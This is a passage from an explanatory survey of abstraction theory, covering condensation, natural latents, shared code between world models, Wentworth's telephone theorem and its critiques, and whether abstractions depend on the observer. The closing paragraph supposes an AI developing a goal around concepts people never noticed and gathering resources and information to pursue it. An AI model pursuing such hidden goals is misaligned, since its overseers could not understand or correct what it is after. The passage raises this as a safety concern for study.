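Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, also gives each group of variables its own latent, but it chooses the latents by how much information must be read to use them. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the idea with an information desk where clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor can ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so material used in several answers should go in a shared notebook, separate from the notebooks for material used in only one answer. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together.

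In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables X₁, …, Xₙ. Each group A of them has a latent Λ_A, and the latents for all the groups that include Xᵢ must together determine Xᵢ. The cost of asking about a group B is

cost(B) = Σ H(Λ_A | latents of larger groups containing A),

summed over every group A that overlaps B. The cost can't be less than the joint entropy of the variables in B. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every B.

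For Ann's and Ben's observations, the costs depend on what goes in the shared notebook:

| Shared notebook | Cost of Ann's observation (bits) | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.585 | 3.170 |
| Both observations in full | 2.252 | 2.252 |
| Whether the face is 1 or 2 | 1.585 | 2.252 |
| Lowest possible | 1.585 | 2.252 |

Only the meet achieves the minimum in both columns.

*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies the idea to 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters in two groups, and the clusters all have roughly the same shape. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones is efficient for questions about the whole set but very wasteful for questions about one late point. A model with separate variables for the common shape, the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the noise in each point does well on most questions. In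 a perfect condensation, each given variable, here a point, must determine every latent variable that contributes to it. The second model isn't perfect because one point doesn't reveal its cluster's centre exactly.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree on their concepts, where a concept is a latent together with all the latents above it. Kirchner (2026) sums this up in *Elementary condensation* by saying that there is "a right answer" to which concepts are in the data. If the condensations are only approximate, some information may end up in neighbouring latents, so the theorem compares a concept in one condensation with a slightly larger collection of latents in the other.

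Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. Putting a natural latent in a notebook shared by all the variables turns it into a condensation. A condensation also gives a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of the variables, which can be worked out from all but one of them. So a single condensation can contain natural latents at many levels.

Good condensations don't always exist. With two fair coins and their xor, any latent shared by two of the variables would have to be a function of each, and so constant. Storing the variables in three separate notebooks takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, so it doesn't solve the problem of one-way functions. The theory also depends on visitors asking several questions at once. If they asked one at a time, the clerks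 could keep a separate notebook for each answer, and shared concepts would save nothing.

### Code that world models share

All these proposals need variables to start from. An alternative is to start with several complete world models and look for computations they share. This generalises the *algorithmic Markov condition*, which replaces random variables with strings and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. Under this condition, the shortest joint description of several strings describes each one given its direct causes in a graph.

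Now replace the strings with two agents' world models, f and g, which turn observations of strawberries into predictions. The agents share a concept if the shortest joint description of f and g has the form

f(x) = a(h(x)), g(x) = b(h(x)), with K(f, g) = K(h) + K(a) + K(b),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Here h computes beliefs about strawberries, and a and b derive each agent's predictions from them. If h takes 900 bits and a and b take 100 each, the joint description takes 1,100 bits, compared with 2,000 for two separate descriptions. With more agents, the same idea gives a network of overlapping abstractions.

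In terms of partitions, h only has to be at least as fine as the join of f and g, and even the raw observations meet that condition. But h must also allow a and b to be short programs. None of this requires looking inside the models, since it depends only on how they respond to observations.

However, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Program length also doesn't reflect running time, so a program that reverses a one-way permutation by trying every input is short even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. And two models might share a sorting routine, which would shorten their joint description even though it isn't a concept of anything in the world.

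### The 2023 critique and the replies

Erik and colleagues also objected that the theorems don't separate individual concepts. Any patch of a spinning gear reveals the gear's temperature and its speed of rotation, and therefore any weighted sum of the two. The theory identifies all this shared information at once and gives no reason to prefer "temperature" and "speed" over two arbitrary mixtures of them. Condensation can separate concepts that different groups of variables share, but that doesn't help here because every patch reveals both quantities.

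Another objection was that the early results concerned infinite distances. Wentworth's *telephone theorem* covers a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message passed along a line of people. It shows that, as the chain grows infinitely long, the only information that survives is carried by quantities that each link passes on perfectly. But a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away and not to anyone in another galaxy, so most useful concepts exist only at finite distances. Wentworth accepted this and later said that the finite case had been harder than expected. The error terms in the 2025 theorem partly address the objection, since they apply to two particular parts of the world and don't require a limit.

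Wentworth also accepted that the theory didn't yet cover how minds encode abstractions, and said this was then the main focus of the work. Wentworth separately withdrew a claim to have basically proved that distant parts of a physical system depend on each other only through low-dimensional summaries.

Erik and colleagues also noted that no theorem showed that minds will learn these abstractions, and that Wentworth had run few experiments to test the hypothesis, although it was meant to be empirical. Wentworth answered that finding the right definitions came first because experiments are hard to interpret without them. Wentworth and Lorell have since given a plausible, intuitive reason to expect convergence, though not a theorem about learning. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so using it should help a system with limited bandwidth. It is also the largest redundant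 variable, so tracking it should help a system that can't rely on any single input.

### Whether good abstractions depend on the observer

Pressure may seem a natural summary of a gas only because people care about large-scale behaviour. Someone who cared only about the position of one molecule would want a different partition of the gas's microscopic states. The two partitions are almost independent, so knowing the pressure barely helps to find the molecule.

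Wentworth disagrees that the goal makes much difference here. Collisions quickly amplify tiny errors, so nobody can predict where the molecule will be much later without impossibly precise measurements. For anyone with ordinary instruments, pressure, volume and temperature contain practically all the available information about the later state, including the molecule's position. So an observer can't simply choose which partition to track.

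This defence makes abstractions depend on an observer's instruments, and Wentworth accepted that. In the die example, the natural latent also depends on what Ann and Ben can observe. For their original observations, it records whether the face is 1 or 2. If Ben sees only whether the face is odd or even, the two observations are independent, and their natural latent is a constant.

Others think the world itself makes some abstractions better than others. Daniel Dennett's example of a bad one is the centre of the US population, which anyone can define but which explains almost nothing. They think pressure, by contrast, is useful for so many purposes that almost any mind would discover it. Critics reply that counting purposes can't establish this, because every partition with three blocks determines exactly five partitions, whether or not its blocks are sensible. To say that pressure is useful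 for more purposes, we have to decide which purposes matter.

Condensation makes that decision explicit, because Demski interprets its given variables as the questions someone wants to answer. Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and aims only for agreement between observers. Even so, once the questions are fixed, there is one correct set of concepts whenever a perfect condensation exists.

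One worry in AI safety is that a system might develop a goal involving a molecular pattern that people have never noticed, and form concepts to match. Wentworth expects any dangerous AI to be general enough to learn whatever abstractions it needs, much as a player who won't learn a game's winning condition until late collects resources and information that would be useful whatever the condition turns out to be. People have the same ability, so they could learn the AI's unfamiliar concepts once they paid attention to them, and they can extend their senses with instruments such as thermal cameras. If this is right, differences in instruments and goals should matter less as agents become more capable. The agreement theorems can't confirm this, because they assume that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations.
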